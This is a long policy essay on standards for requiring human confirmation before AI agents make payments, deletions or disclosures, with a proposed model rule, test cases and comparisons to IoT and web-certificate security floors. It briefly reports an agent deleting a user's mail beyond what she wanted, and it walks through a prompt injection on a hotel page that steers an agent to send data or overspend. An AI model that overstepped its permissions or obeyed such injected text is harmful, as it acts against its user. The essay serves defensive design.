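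Both give a client application a standard way to stop a tool call and wait for a person, but neither lists the calls that should stop. OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard comes closer to providing such a list, and its wording is a good starting point for a testable rule.

### Microsoft's Agent Control Specification

Microsoft released the Agent Control Specification on 2 June as part of its Agent Governance Toolkit, a set of security tools for agents. Microsoft argued that companies had scattered their rules across system prompts, application code and separate filters, so a security team couldn't review them in one place. Ordinary access control also doesn't account for what an agent has already done. For example, an agent can safely post meeting summaries to Slack until it reads a confidential document. After that, a similar post could leak the document's contents.

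Under the Agent Control Specification, the client pauses at eight points and asks for a verdict. These are the start and end of a session, the arrival of input, the moments before and after each request to the model, the moments before and after each tool call, and the final output. A confirmation rule mainly needs the pause before a tool call. The original release had four verdicts:

- **Allow** lets the action go ahead.
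- **Warn** lets it go ahead but records or shows a warning.
- **Deny** blocks it.
- **Escalate** holds it for approval. Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification* defines this as approval by a human.

The toolkit's version adds "transform", which changes the content before the action goes ahead. In Microsoft's *Tutorial 55*, for example, a policy removes a tracking code from an email before the agent sends it.

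The system fails closed, so the verdict is "deny" if the policy can't run or the settings point to a field that doesn't exist. This doesn't protect against omissions in the policy itself. The tutorial's policy allows everything by default and blocks email to one outside domain, so a message to any other outside domain would go through without causing an error. A policy for payments or deletions should default to "deny" or "escalate".

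Microsoft also has a common set of test cases that check whether its software kits for different programming languages return the same verdict for the same situation. A company can then move an agent between languages without rewriting its policy. However, matching verdicts don't show that the client enforces them.

Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* page lists the current version as 0.3.1-beta, and details may change before the full release. IBM, KPMG and the network security company Aviatrix tried ACS in a private preview, and CrewAI, which makes a framework for building agents, supports it. The page includes their endorsements but no figures for how many working agents use ACS.

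Aviatrix's *Containment Plugin for Microsoft Agent Control Specification* describes the main gap, which is that nobody can guarantee that every agent in a company loads and follows the policy. Aviatrix sells network controls as the remedy, but the problem is real, because an agent that an employee installs privately would never request a verdict.

### One payment in Microsoft's format

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a plumber's invoice for €420, and the model requests a tool called "send_payment". A settings file called the manifest specifies which policy to apply before a tool call and where to find the call's arguments. The policy, written in a language called Rego, could contain this rule:

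```
verdict := {"decision": "escalate", "reason": "payment"} if {
    input.intervention_point == "pre_tool_call"
    input.tool.name == "send_payment"
}
```

The payment then goes through these steps:

1. The client holds the call and assembles a snapshot, which contains the tool's name, the payee, the €420 and any other facts the policy needs.
2. The policy engine applies the rule and returns "escalate".
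3. The client passes the payment to whatever approval system the company has set up, such as a dialog on the user's screen. If no approval system is available, the client must block the payment.
4. If the user approves, the client sends the call to the payment service. If the user refuses, the client blocks it.
5. If the manifest also applies a policy after tool calls, the client submits the result for a further check.

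| Part of the exchange | What the Agent Control Specification fixes | What the client or the policy's author supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A check before the tool runs | Which payments need approval |
| Facts | The structure of the input | The facts themselves, including earlier actions |
| Display | An optional message for the client | What the user sees |
| Scope of the yes | A link between the approval and the input that the policy judged | The code that enforces the link |
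| Nobody to ask | The client blocks the call | How long to wait for someone who is slow to answer |

The link in the fourth row comes from Microsoft's *AGENTS.md*, a file of instructions for people and agents working on the code. The link should mean that an approval for €420 doesn't also cover €4,200. The verdict has no field for an expiry time.

A small change to the policy could accidentally let a payment through without approval. Suppose someone edits the policy to require approval only for payments above €100, using a condition on the "amount" field. If another version of the tool names that field "total", the condition isn't met and the default verdict applies. Rego doesn't treat a missing field as an error, so failing closed on errors wouldn't stop the payment. With the tutorial's default of "allow", the €420 payment would go through without a prompt.

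The policy engine also stores nothing between calls. This makes verdicts easy to reproduce, because the same snapshot and policy always give the same verdict as long as any outside checks return the same results. But a running limit, such as asking the user again after €100 of small payments, works only if the client keeps the total and includes it in every snapshot.

By default, Microsoft leaves tool arguments out of the log to keep private data from spreading. Someone investigating a disputed payment could see that it went to "escalate" but would need another record to find the payee and amount.

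### The Agent Control Standard

The Agent Control Standard launched on 27 May. Two of its coordinators work at Zenity, which sells security for agents. OWASP (2026) announced in September that it had received the standard as a donation. The latest version appears to be 0.1.0, released at launch.

Its main idea is a "Guardian Agent", a separate program that can allow, block or change what an agent does. Because the Agent Control Standard fixes the format of the messages between the two, a company could in principle buy its agent from one vendor and the guardian from another. It has three parts:

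- **Hooks** are the points where the agent pauses and reports to the guardian. Version 0.1.0 has 16, and a minimal product needs six, including one before each tool call.
- **Tracing** records each step in formats that companies' security monitoring systems already read.
- **The inventory** lists the agent's models, tools, tool servers, data sources and memory. OWASP's *Inspect with AgBOM* adds who wrote each component and which version is running.

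The guardian has five possible responses: allow, deny, modify, ask and defer. A confirmation rule would use "ask". The inventory could also help, because an agent may gain a new payment tool partway through a session, and the guardian could then require a review before the tool's first use. But only an optional extension requires the agent to report such changes. Under the basic inventory option, the agent sends one list at the start.

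Evidence of what the user approved is also optional. The standard's core specifies a linked record of every step, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. The core only recommends storing a fingerprint of each request's content, but the audit extension requires it. Without the fingerprint, the chain protects the record that a payment request was answered, but not the payee or the amount.

During the review of version 0.1.0, a contributor to the Agent Control Standard raised a more basic problem with "defer". It could mean that the agent waits for a set time and then applies a fallback decision, or that it sends more information and gets a new decision, for which the standard doesn't define a message. An agent built on one reading and a guardian built on the other would fail on every deferred action, although both could claim to conform. The reviewers left the question for a later version.

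Other parts are unfinished. At the launch, groups were still working on agent identity and on coding agents. Under an undated roadmap, the Agent Control Standard will not extend the Model Context Protocol to support "deny" and "modify" until version 3.

So far, only security vendors seem to be adopting the specification. Fogel (2026), in *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents*, reports that Pillar Security, a founding contributor, is adopting it across its products. The launch and donation announcements don't name any maker of a widely used agent as an adopter. Support from these makers matters most because a guardian can't stop a call unless the agent has the hooks.

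### How OWASP grades human approval

The AI Security Verification Standard is a list of checks for developers and auditors. Version 1.0, the latest stable release as of August, has 191 requirements at three levels. Level 1 is for every AI system, Level 2 for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and Level 3 for critical infrastructure and similar uses. OWASP recommends that most production systems reach at least Level 2.

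Each requirement begins with "Verify that", which encourages its writers to specify things an auditor can check. An early OWASP draft asked auditors to verify that privileged or irreversible actions "require explicit human-in-loop approval", which a company might have met with a written procedure. By April 2026, OWASP's *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security* required "an execution gate that blocks" such actions until the software has received and verified a person's approval. An auditor can test the gate by requesting a transfer, withholding approval and checking that the transfer is blocked.

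The April text gives five examples of actions that need the gate: code merges or deployments, financial transfers, changes to user access, destructive deletions and external notifications. It grades the requirements like this:

| Requirement | Level |
|---|---|
| Block the action until a person approves | 1 |
| Show the full details, such as the command, recipient and amount | 2 |
| Tie the approval cryptographically to those details, the requester and the context | 2 |
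| Accept each approval only once | 2 |
| Reject approvals after a set time | 2 |
| Where rollback is feasible, define and test it | 3 |

OWASP edited and renumbered the chapter before releasing version 1.0, so the final wording differs in places. For this reason, OWASP advises people to cite requirements with the version number. The final version still includes human approval for high-impact actions, according to *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, an account by Beard, a consultant at the assurance company LRQA.

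Under this grading, a Level 1 product could ask "Approve payment?" without naming the payee, then reuse that approval for another payment. Cryptographic signatures may be too much for a simple internal tool, but showing the payee and comparing the arguments before the call runs take very little code, so both checks belong at the same level as the gate.

Another April requirement, at Level 2, is that ordinary software or a policy engine must enforce access decisions, "never" the AI model itself. This clearly excludes an agent that grants itself permission, but it's less clear whether it excludes Claude Code's classifier, which is a separate model. Like the Five Eyes guidance, the standard leaves each organisation to define high-risk actions.

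Some proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force are stricter about approval. In *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), the approver signs a fingerprint of the action together with the policy, an expiry time and a number that prevents reuse. The July version also bars whoever started an action from approving it, which would have stopped the insider in the Five Eyes example from approving the deletion of the firewall logs. The proposal is still a draft, and the task force hasn't adopted it as a standard.

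Schrock (2026) points out in *The Agent Action Control Manifest*, another draft, that most of these formats define what an approval record looks like but not which record a particular irreversible action needs.

### A model rule

The rule below illustrates how a standard could fill that gap. No standards body has proposed it. The capitalised words have the meanings Bradner gave them.

1. **Actions.** The client MUST hold a tool call until the user confirms it if the call would:
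   - spend money or commit the user to spending it;
   - delete or overwrite data that the user couldn't restore for at least 30 days;
   - send a message or file to a recipient the user hasn't approved before, or publish anything;
   - disclose a password, an identity document, or health or financial records;
   - give someone access to an account, or switch off a security control or log.
2. **Classification.** Ordinary code outside the agent's model MUST decide whether clause 1 applies. The model's judgement, or a label from an untrusted tool server, MAY add a confirmation but MUST NOT remove one. If the code can't classify a call, the client MUST ask.
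3. **Display.** The prompt MUST show the action, the recipient or target, any amount, and what the call would send or delete. The client MUST take these details from the call or the service's records, not from the agent's description. It MAY shorten a long list if it shows the number of items and lets the user open the rest.
4. **Binding.** A confirmation covers only the calls and arguments shown, works once and expires after ten minutes. If an argument changes, the client MUST ask again.
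5. **No answer.** If the user doesn't answer within ten minutes, or the client can't reach them, it MUST refuse the call.
6. **Alternatives.** The client MAY skip the prompt if:
   - the user has set a standing rule that names the recipients or targets, sets a maximum amount or number, and ends within 30 days; or
   - an automatic check has passed an independent test for that class of action.

The 30-day condition in clause 1 lets a tester check whether a deletion is reversible. It also gives platforms a reason to keep deleted files that long, since agents could then delete them without asking. Under this rule, Yue's agent could have moved her old newsletters to the trash without asking if her mail service kept them there for 30 days, but it would have had to ask before emptying the trash.

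Clause 2 lets a model make the client more cautious but never less cautious. This is compatible with the advice of both the Five Eyes agencies and Anthropic.

The drawback is that a coding agent would constantly ask the user for confirmation, because ordinary code often can't tell what a terminal command will do. A developer could avoid this by running commands in a sandbox with no network access and recoverable files, where few commands would meet the conditions in clause 1. Alternatively, the developer could use an automatic check that has passed the test in clause 6.

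The ten-minute limit will sometimes block an action the user wanted. The agent can request it again in the morning, and the delay is inconvenient but rarely causes serious harm.

### A test for each clause

The tester needs a scripted stand-in for the model that requests the same calls in the same order every time, and a dummy tool server that records what it receives. The results then depend on the client rather than on variation in the model's behavior.

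| Clause | Test | The client passes if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Actions | Request one call of each kind and leave the prompts unanswered. Repeat the deletion through a terminal command. | The server receives none of the calls and the file is still there |
| 2. Classification | Label a deleting tool as read-only, have the stand-in claim that the user already agreed, and add an unknown tool | It asks every time |
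| 3. Display | Request a payment while the agent's text gives a different payee and amount, then an email to 40 people | The prompt shows the real payee and amount, and the user can see all 40 addresses |
| 4. Binding | Approve a €90 payment and change it to €95 before it runs. In separate runs, reuse an approval and use one after 11 minutes. | None of these payments goes through |
| 5. No answer | Close the app while a prompt is open, and separately let a prompt time out | The server receives nothing |
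| 6. Standing rules | Allow up to €50 at one shop, then request €55 there and €20 at another shop | It asks both times |
| 6. Automatic checks | Run harmful calls that the developer has never seen | Misses stay within the published limit |

The tester should repeat these tests on every device the client supports, because ChatGPT reportedly blocked a deletion on Android that it would have asked the user to confirm elsewhere.

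A client that asked the user to confirm every call could pass almost all of these tests, so the tester should also run several hundred harmless calls and publish the share that triggered a confirmation prompt. A limit on that share could come later, once buyers have figures to compare.

For the automatic check, the number of test calls matters. If a check misses a fraction *m* of harmful calls, its chance of catching all *n* calls in a test is:

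**(1 − m)ⁿ**

A check that misses 5% of harmful calls has a slightly less than 5% chance of catching 59 in a row. A perfect score on 59 harmful calls therefore supports, with 95% confidence, a miss rate below 5%. Supporting a rate below 1% takes a perfect score on 299. Even if Anthropic's classifier had caught all 52 real cases of overreach in its set, that would have been too few to establish the 5% limit. The calculation assumes that the test calls are independent and resemble the harm users will meet, which is harder to arrange than a large number of calls.

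### Six calls for one trip

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight to Lisbon and the hotel they used last time, and to tell their colleague Marta when the flight lands. The user has previously approved Marta as a recipient and set a standing rule that lets the agent spend up to €250 at that hotel this month.

| Tool call | Does clause 1 apply? | What the client does |
|---|---|---|
| Search for flights | No | Runs it |
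| Read the user's calendar | No | Runs it |
| Buy a flight for €180 | Yes, it spends money | Asks, showing the airline, flight, dates and price |
| Book the hotel for €230 | Yes, it spends money | Runs it under the standing rule |
| Send the passport number to the airline | Yes, it discloses an identity document | Asks, showing the airline and the number |
| Email Marta the arrival time | No | Runs it |

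The user answers two prompts instead of six. Clause 4 would also let the client combine them, since one confirmation can cover several calls if the prompt lists them all. In Microsoft's format, the result would be "escalate" for the flight and passport calls and "allow" for the others.

If the fare rises to €195 after the user confirms, the confirmation no longer applies and the client prompts the user again, as a bank must under dynamic linking. If the user is on a train without a signal, the client rejects the purchase after ten minutes and the cheap fare may be gone. A standing rule for that airline and date, with a maximum of €200, would avoid this.

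Suppose the hotel's web page contains a prompt injection. If it tells the agent to email the itinerary to an unfamiliar address, the client asks the user to confirm because the recipient is new. If it steers the agent towards a more expensive room at €245, the booking stays within the standing rule and goes through without confirmation. The rule then limits the loss to €15 but doesn't prevent it.

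Clause 1 would be hardest to apply to the passport. The client can look for the passport number in the arguments, since it follows a known pattern and may already be in the user's profile. But the client would probably miss a photograph of the passport in a file called "scan3.jpg". If the agent attached that file to the email to Marta, an approved recipient, the client could send it without confirmation. A standard might require confirmation for any attachment the client can't inspect, though this would interrupt users more often.

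### Settling the list and the numbers

A standards body could start the list with actions that appear in both the government advice and OWASP's five examples. To test the wording, it could collect real tool calls from several platforms and have people label each one independently. Calls that nearly everyone labels the same way would become test cases. Calls that people label differently, like the calendar invitation that divided the WebMCP group, would show where the wording needs work.

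For some disputed actions, notifying the user may be enough. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions into "autonomous", "notify" and "approve" by impact and reversibility. An invitation that the user can withdraw could go in the "notify" category, so the agent would send it and inform the user.

Schrock proposes a public document that specifies the evidence each irreversible action needs. If each service published its own, the details could be more exact than in a central list, since an airline, for example, knows which of its fares are refundable. But a shop that loses sales with every extra prompt has a reason to understate the risk. A central list could therefore set the minimum, and services could add actions to it but not remove any.

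The model rule has no minimum payment, so a €2 bus ticket needs either a prompt or a standing rule. One way to set a threshold is to rearrange the break-even condition for permission prompts, so that it gives the smallest loss worth a prompt:

**L > c / (p × d)**

If an interruption costs $0.17 (c) and a user notices half of all wrong payments (d), the threshold is $34 when one payment in 100 is wrong (p) and $340 when one in 1,000 is. At the 13.6% detection rate from Anthropic's tester study, the thresholds would be $125 and $1,250. Nobody has published reliable figures for how often agents make wrong payments, so the body would have to start with a cautious threshold, add a running total so that small payments can't accumulate without confirmation, and revise both as platforms report confirmed errors.

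A company that wants an exemption should have to prove its case. An outside tester would hold the test calls, and the exemption would cover only the class of action tested. It should lapse when the company changes the model or the check in a way that could affect the result. Models now change every few months, so retesting has to be cheap and mostly automatic.

The pass mark will be contentious. A company could fairly argue that its check only needs to beat the prompt it replaces, but that would be an easy standard to meet because people did so badly in Anthropic's study. The body should also set an absolute limit for each class, with stricter limits for payments and permanent deletions than for messages.

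The parts that age quickly should have a separate revision cycle from the rest. Binding an approval to its arguments will probably make as much sense in five years as it does now, but the list of actions and the thresholds may need a review every six months, so they could go in an annex with its own version number. Locking each release and making changes in a new one, as OWASP does, would let a contract or a court refer to a fixed text.

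Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* also distinguishes the behaviour required of every conforming product from the default behaviour of Microsoft's own software. The same distinction would be useful in a confirmation standard, which would require products to hold the call pending confirmation and treat a dialog box as one default way to ask.

The body should also require two independently built clients to pass the same tests before it publishes a version. Developers trying to make two products work together would soon have discovered that "defer" had two meanings.

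It isn't obvious which body should maintain the requirements and tests. Forkast names OWASP, NIST and the Agentic AI Foundation as groups writing rules for agents without formal coordination. OWASP has the most usable wording. The Foundation hosts the Model Context Protocol, whose clients would have to show the confirmation prompts, and NIST's standards influence courts and government buyers. OWASP could maintain the requirements and the Foundation could maintain the tests, with NIST referring to both.

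Whoever writes the list of actions that require confirmation will need to include people who don't sell agents or agent security, because platform makers gain from a short list and security vendors from a long one. Users have to answer the prompts, and other people receive the messages that users' agents send, so both groups should have a vote.

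## Arguments for and against a common security floor

A platform maker could decide not to follow the model rule. A common security floor would remove that choice and cover more than user confirmation. Two existing floors give some evidence of how well this works. The UK government enforces one for internet-connected home devices, and browser makers enforce one for web certificates.

### Three duties for connected devices

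In 2018 the UK government published 13 voluntary guidelines for securing consumer products such as cameras, speakers and thermostats. ETSI, a European standards body, published a matching standard, EN 303 645, in 2020. The UK then turned part of it into law. According to DSIT's *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a study for what was then the UK's technology department, manufacturers have had three duties since 29 April 2024:

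- They can't ship devices with passwords that are shared, guessable or numbered in sequence.
- They have to publish a contact for reporting security problems and say when the person reporting will get a reply.
- They have to state the minimum period for which they will provide security updates.

Attackers infect such devices mainly by cracking weak passwords, which the first duty addresses, and by exploiting flaws in network services. A reporting contact makes the manufacturer more likely to hear about those flaws. The third duty is weaker, since a manufacturer can meet it by promising very little.

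Just before the law took effect, researchers surveyed 33 manufacturers for DSIT. Of these, 58% had a reporting contact for all their products, 52% met the password rule and 27% published an update period. These figures probably overstate compliance. The researchers had identified 394 manufacturers, and some were reluctant to take part because they feared the consequences of admitting non-compliance. When the researchers looked for public evidence from 70 companies, they found a reporting contact for only about a third.

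Panesar, Neve and colleagues (2026), in *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT*, have a longer series. Each year they check whether popular manufacturers around the world offer a way to report a vulnerability:

| Year | Manufacturers with a reporting contact |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.7% |
| 2019 | 13.3% |
| 2020 | 18.9% |
| 2021 | 21.6% |
| 2022 | 27.1% |
| 2023 | 24.0% |
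| 2024 | 35.6% |
| 2025 | 40.5% |

The largest rise, 11.6 points, came in the year the UK law took effect. It's hard to say how much of it the law caused, because adoption was already rising, the list of manufacturers changes every year, and a big expansion of the list in 2023 had pulled that year's figure down. In 2025, 27.7% of the 491 manufacturers passed a stricter test based on the UK's reporting duty, which also requires some information on response times. Some of these companies may not sell in the UK, so this figure isn't a compliance rate.

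The results from shops are better evidence. UK law also binds importers and retailers, and every popular manufacturer sampled at three UK retailers had a reporting policy, though the samples were small, with at most 15 manufacturers per retailer. None of this evidence shows whether attackers now break into fewer devices, which is the effect that matters.

Little enforcement has been visible so far. The regulator, the Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), can order a company to comply, stop selling a product or recall it. The maximum penalty is £10 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, plus up to £20,000 a day if the breach continues. But OPSS lists its published enforcement actions for October 2025 to March 2026 under construction products and product safety, with no heading for device security. CMS, a law firm, calls OPSS's approach so far proportionate and pragmatic.

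OPSS may have settled some cases through private advice. It also has many other responsibilities, from tumble dryers that catch fire to illegal timber, and about 307,000 businesses fall within its remit. No one has to test a device before it goes on sale. Manufacturers declare their own compliance, as InterTradeIreland's *Understanding the UK Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act* explains.

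### Certificates and the browsers that reject them

When a browser opens a bank's website, it checks a certificate, a signed statement that ties the site's name to its encryption key. Companies called certification authorities issue these certificates, and each browser maker decides which issuers to trust. Any trusted issuer can issue a certificate for any website, so one careless issuer puts every site at risk.

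The CA/Browser Forum, a group of certificate issuers and browser makers, sets a security floor called the Baseline Requirements, which specify, among other things, how an issuer must check that a customer controls a website's domain name. Sectigo's *What are the Baseline Requirements?* points out that the Forum is voluntary and cannot enforce them. Browser makers can, because few customers would buy certificates that trigger a full-page warning in Chrome.

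In October 2026, browser and operating system makers blocked an issuer's compromised certificates within three days of a report. On 17 October a researcher called Wayne reported that eMudhra, an Indian issuer, had generated eight signing keys so badly that anyone could recover them from public certificates. Wayne proved it by signing a short message with each key. Firefox and Chrome blocked the affected certificates the same day, Apple on the 19th and Microsoft on the 20th, according to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a website about the incident.

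Google then removed one of eMudhra's two root certificates from Chrome. Root certificates are the top-level certificates from which a browser's trust derives. In November Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new website certificates issued under the other root. It explained in the Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) that it was doing so because eMudhra hadn't shown convincingly that the problem was limited to the eight keys. By then eMudhra had decided to leave the global website certificate business.

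Browsers responded within days, but the keys had been weak since April 2025. For 18 months, anyone who noticed could have impersonated a website to software that didn't check public certificate logs. Users of the main browsers were safe because those browsers check the logs, which had no entries for these keys. Nobody knows whether attackers targeted other programs, many of which stayed exposed until they were updated.

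The penalty also affected eMudhra's customers. EconoTimes' *Google to Remove emSign ECC Root CA* (2026) reports that the company first estimated that about 30,000 certificates needed migrating. Firefox users complained that two Indian government sites wouldn't load, according to Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2026), the public case file. India's technology ministry described the effects on Indian websites as brief and limited.

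Browser makers also withdraw trust when there is no emergency. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) announced that the company would not trust future certificates issued by Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, after a pattern of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. *Two certificate authorities booted* cites a count by the researcher Ryan Hurst that puts such events at about one every 15 months. The threat of losing trust is therefore credible, although nobody can observe how many bad certificates there would be without it.

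Audits have been the weaker part of the system. In June, four months before the eMudhra report, Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026) acknowledged that ordinary audit reports give only a limited view of an issuer's actual controls and how auditors tested them. Mozilla will require much more detailed reports for audit periods starting in July 2027 or later. An auditor who checked an agent platform's written confirmation policy, but didn't test whether a payment could go through without confirmation, could similarly miss a failure.

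### What baselines for AI already require

ETSI adopted a floor for AI in December 2025. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as EN 304 223, sets out 13 principles for the whole life of a system, from design to disposal. It's voluntary, though a separate ETSI specification describes how to assess conformance. (ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and forbids the word "must" in its own standards, so a reader who had just learned Bradner's keywords would have to start again.)

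The standard covers an agent's actions only indirectly. It requires companies to give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, and to log what the system and its users do. It recommends that they build the system so that people can oversee it. It does not require anyone to approve a payment or a deletion before it happens.

One provision could still have a large effect on permission prompts. If a company relies on human oversight to control a risk, it must "design, develop, verify and maintain" technical measures that reduce the risk through that oversight. Read strictly, this requires the company to verify that a prompt reduces the risk before counting the risk as controlled. That would be hard for prompts that performed as badly as those in Anthropic's tester study. ETSI doesn't specify how large the reduction must be, though, so a company could argue that a small one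 is enough.

The EU Cyber Resilience Act sets a legal security floor for hardware and software that connects to other devices or networks. It requires secure default settings, protection against unauthorised access, records of security-relevant activity and a process for handling vulnerabilities. Panesar and colleagues note that it also extends vulnerability reporting to the authorities. Its first duties were due to start in 2026, and it takes full effect in 2027, according to IoT Insider.

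The Act would apply to many agents that companies sell as software for a user's computer, but it's less clear how far it covers agents that people use only through a website. Like ETSI's standard, the Act requires protection against intruders but doesn't require a person to approve what the product does with legitimate access. Yue's agent had permission to use her inbox and no intruder was involved, so software that met every requirement in the Act could still have deleted her mail.

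### Six controls besides confirmation

A floor for agents could start from these baselines and make them more specific:

| Control | What a platform would have to do | What ETSI's AI baseline has |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Start each task with the narrowest access that works, such as read-only mail | A requirement to grant only the permissions needed |
| Isolation | Run commands where they can't reach unrelated files, accounts or networks | A requirement for separate environments, but only for development and tuning |
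| Logs | Record each call, its arguments and any approval | A requirement to log system and user actions |
| Undo | Keep deleted or overwritten files for a fixed period | A recommendation to be able to restore a known good state |
| Safe defaults | Ship with risky permissions turned off | No specific rule |
| Vulnerability reporting | Publish a contact and a time for replying | A requirement to publish a disclosure policy |

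Most alternatives to confirmation prompts work even if the user isn't paying attention, which is their main advantage. Undo can reverse an action afterward, and isolation limits how much an agent can damage before anyone notices.

Undo, isolation, detailed logs and least privilege also have limits that confirmation doesn't share. Neither undo nor isolation helps once an agent has emailed a contract to the wrong person. Detailed logs can leak private data, so a security floor could require the client to keep the full log on the user's machine and send the vendor only an outline. Least privilege is difficult to specify for an open-ended request like "sort out my travel", because the agent may not need the passport number until the last step. Granting access at that step requires a decision, which is often a user confirmation.

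### Why buyers and competition may not be enough

Economists have a common argument for minimum standards when buyers can't judge quality. If buyers can't tell a secure product from an insecure one, they won't pay more for the secure one, and companies have little reason to make it. George Akerlof made the argument about used cars in 1970, and Ross Anderson applied similar economics to computer security in 2001.

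Connected devices are a good example of this. DSIT found that consumers assume their devices are secure, yet hackers working for the consumer group Which? got into dozens of test devices in 2022. The problem may be worse with agents, because buyers notice every interruption but can't see whether an approval covers only the payment on the screen or also a later one.

The argument for a common security floor is weaker for large companies, because they employ security teams, can ask vendors questions and can run their own tests. A floor mostly helps individuals and small firms.

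DSIT also stresses that insecure devices can harm other companies, government and society at large, as well as their owners. An agent's mistakes can likewise harm people other than its user. For example, an agent might send a stranger a confidential file belonging to its user's colleague, who didn't choose the agent and can't switch to a safer one. Even a well-informed buyer would tend to spend too little on protecting people who don't pay for the product.

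Competition may add to the problem. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers reported that some developers see confirmations as friction. If one platform asks before every payment and its rival doesn't, some customers will prefer the rival, at least until something goes wrong. A floor that binds both platforms keeps the more careful one from losing customers for this reason.

The certificate industry has a comparable case. CA/Browser Forum's *Final Minutes for Server Certificate Working Group* (2026) refer to an expected cut in how long certificates stay valid. Shorter lifetimes limit the damage from a bad certificate but make customers renew more often. An issuer that shortened lifetimes alone could therefore lose business, whereas a common rule lets all issuers shorten them together.

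But companies can interrupt users less and still protect them well. Anthropic's classifier stopped far more of the dangerous commands than its testers did, and it asked for confirmation less often. A floor based on the number of prompts would penalize companies for finding better safeguards. Competition is harmful only if companies remove a prompt without replacing it with something effective, so a floor needs criteria for distinguishing effective replacements from ineffective or missing ones.

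The last argument is that many client applications can connect to the same mail service, code repository or company database, so a weakness in one puts the shared data at risk. If a company approves five agents for its customer database and one lets a prompt injection through, the attacker reaches the data no matter how careful the other four are. Google justifies strict treatment of certificate authorities (CAs) on similar grounds, citing "the inherent risk each publicly-trusted CA poses to the internet".

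A poorly secured agent poses a similar problem to a compromised certificate issuer, but usually a smaller one. Someone who steals an issuer's key can impersonate any website to anyone who trusts that issuer, whereas a weak agent mainly endangers its own users, the organisations that give it access and the people they deal with. Google's argument therefore supports a security floor for agents, but it doesn't justify cutting off an entire product for a minor failure.

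### Could a floor preserve a weak control?

Anthropic objects to blanket approval rules on the grounds that people stop paying attention. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) reports similar doubts about relying on human approval when companies run thousands of agents. If a law required a prompt, companies would have to keep it after better methods arrived, and might stop looking for them.

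A common floor can evidently keep weak methods in accepted use for years, as happened with website certificates. The Baseline Requirements long allowed ways of checking control of a website that the industry now considers too weak. The CA/Browser Forum is retiring 11 of them, according to the Chrome Root Program's *HTTPS certificate industry phasing out less secure domain validation methods*. But the owners of a floor can also remove weak methods for everyone at once, which individual customers couldn't have done.

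The UK's password duty avoided much of this problem because it bans a known weakness and lets manufacturers choose a replacement. A rule for agents could similarly ban unapproved payments to strangers and accept any check that passes an independent test, as the model rule does. This wouldn't completely solve the problem, because companies will take the cheapest accepted method, and a confirmation prompt is cheaper than an independent test.

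### Could a minimum become the target?

John Moor, who runs the IoT Security Foundation, writes in the foreword to Panesar and colleagues' study that some manufacturers treat vulnerability reporting as "a checkbox exercise". The data partly support him, as 63 manufacturers in 2025 had a reporting policy but gave no information on response times. A manufacturer can satisfy a researcher's checklist by listing a contact address, but this doesn't fix any vulnerabilities if nobody answers the reports.

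Certificate issuers show signs of the same habit. In July 2026 the Spanish issuer Firmaprofesional reported that its certificates broke a Chrome rule that goes beyond the Baseline Requirements. Its incident report (clopez, 2026, *Firmaprofesional*) compares this with a May case at Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit issuer, and describes that case as relevant to the limits of checking only against the Baseline Requirements.

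Still, these cases don't support the objection, because they don't show that companies lowered their standards to the minimum. Most device manufacturers were already below the floor. Of the 68 that joined Panesar and colleagues' list in 2025, only 16 had any reporting contact. Bringing the other 52 up to a low standard would be an improvement. The risk is greater for agents because some platforms already do more than a floor would require, and a certificate of compliance could give their managers an excuse to cut back. Publishing each product's test results, instead of only whether it passed, would let the better products keep their advantage.

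### Small developers and open source

ACT, the app developers' association, worries about the burden on small firms, and the device survey helps show where the cost arises. Manufacturers told DSIT that the requirements themselves were mostly easy to meet, but that they had trouble working out which products the law covered, preparing the compliance statement and dealing with stock already in the supply chain. Of the 31 manufacturers that answered, 68% had taken or planned to take legal advice, and 52% had arranged or planned outside testing.

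Agents have one advantage here, because a developer can update software more easily than a manufacturer can change a thermostat in a warehouse. Deciding which products are covered would be at least as hard. For example, it isn't obvious whether a spreadsheet with a built-in model that can send email is an agent. A plain list of covered actions and a free test kit would save small developers more money than a shorter list of duties.

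Firmaprofesional's case suggests that common rules can push out smaller firms, although the company didn't identify cost as the cause. Chrome began requiring issuers to keep website certificates in a separate hierarchy from their other certificates. Firmaprofesional twice confirmed that it intended to comply, left three requests for comments or progress unanswered, and missed the June 2026 deadline. None of the seven noncompliant certificates had been used to issue a website certificate. The company decided to leave the browsers' trusted lists and now issues website certificates through DigiCert, a larger rival. The rule probably made the system easier to secure, but it also left one fewer independent issuer.

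It would be fairer to exempt hobby projects only from fees and paperwork than to exempt open-source projects entirely. The public tests would still be run on hobby projects and the results published. A volunteer project may have nobody to fix a failure, but its users would at least know about it. A full exemption would be simplest, and the Cyber Resilience Act largely exempts open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. For agents, though, that could leave out the products that most need a floor, such as OpenClaw.

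### Who writes the rules

Wallsten and Oh Lam's warning about favouring certain vendors also applies to certificates. According to Chrome Root Program's *Moving forward together*, Google may put some changes only in Chrome's own policy instead of taking them through the Forum. An issuer that wants to serve Chrome's users has to follow them either way. Google also issues certificates, so it sets conditions for its competitors.

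Established firms don't always get gentle treatment. Google withdrew trust from Entrust, a long-standing certificate issuer, in 2024. Dickson (2024) wrote in *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store* that Entrust might regain that trust by showing genuine change. Public case files also help, because anyone can read eMudhra's answers and judge whether Google's reaction was fair. Outsiders can't do that with most product bans.

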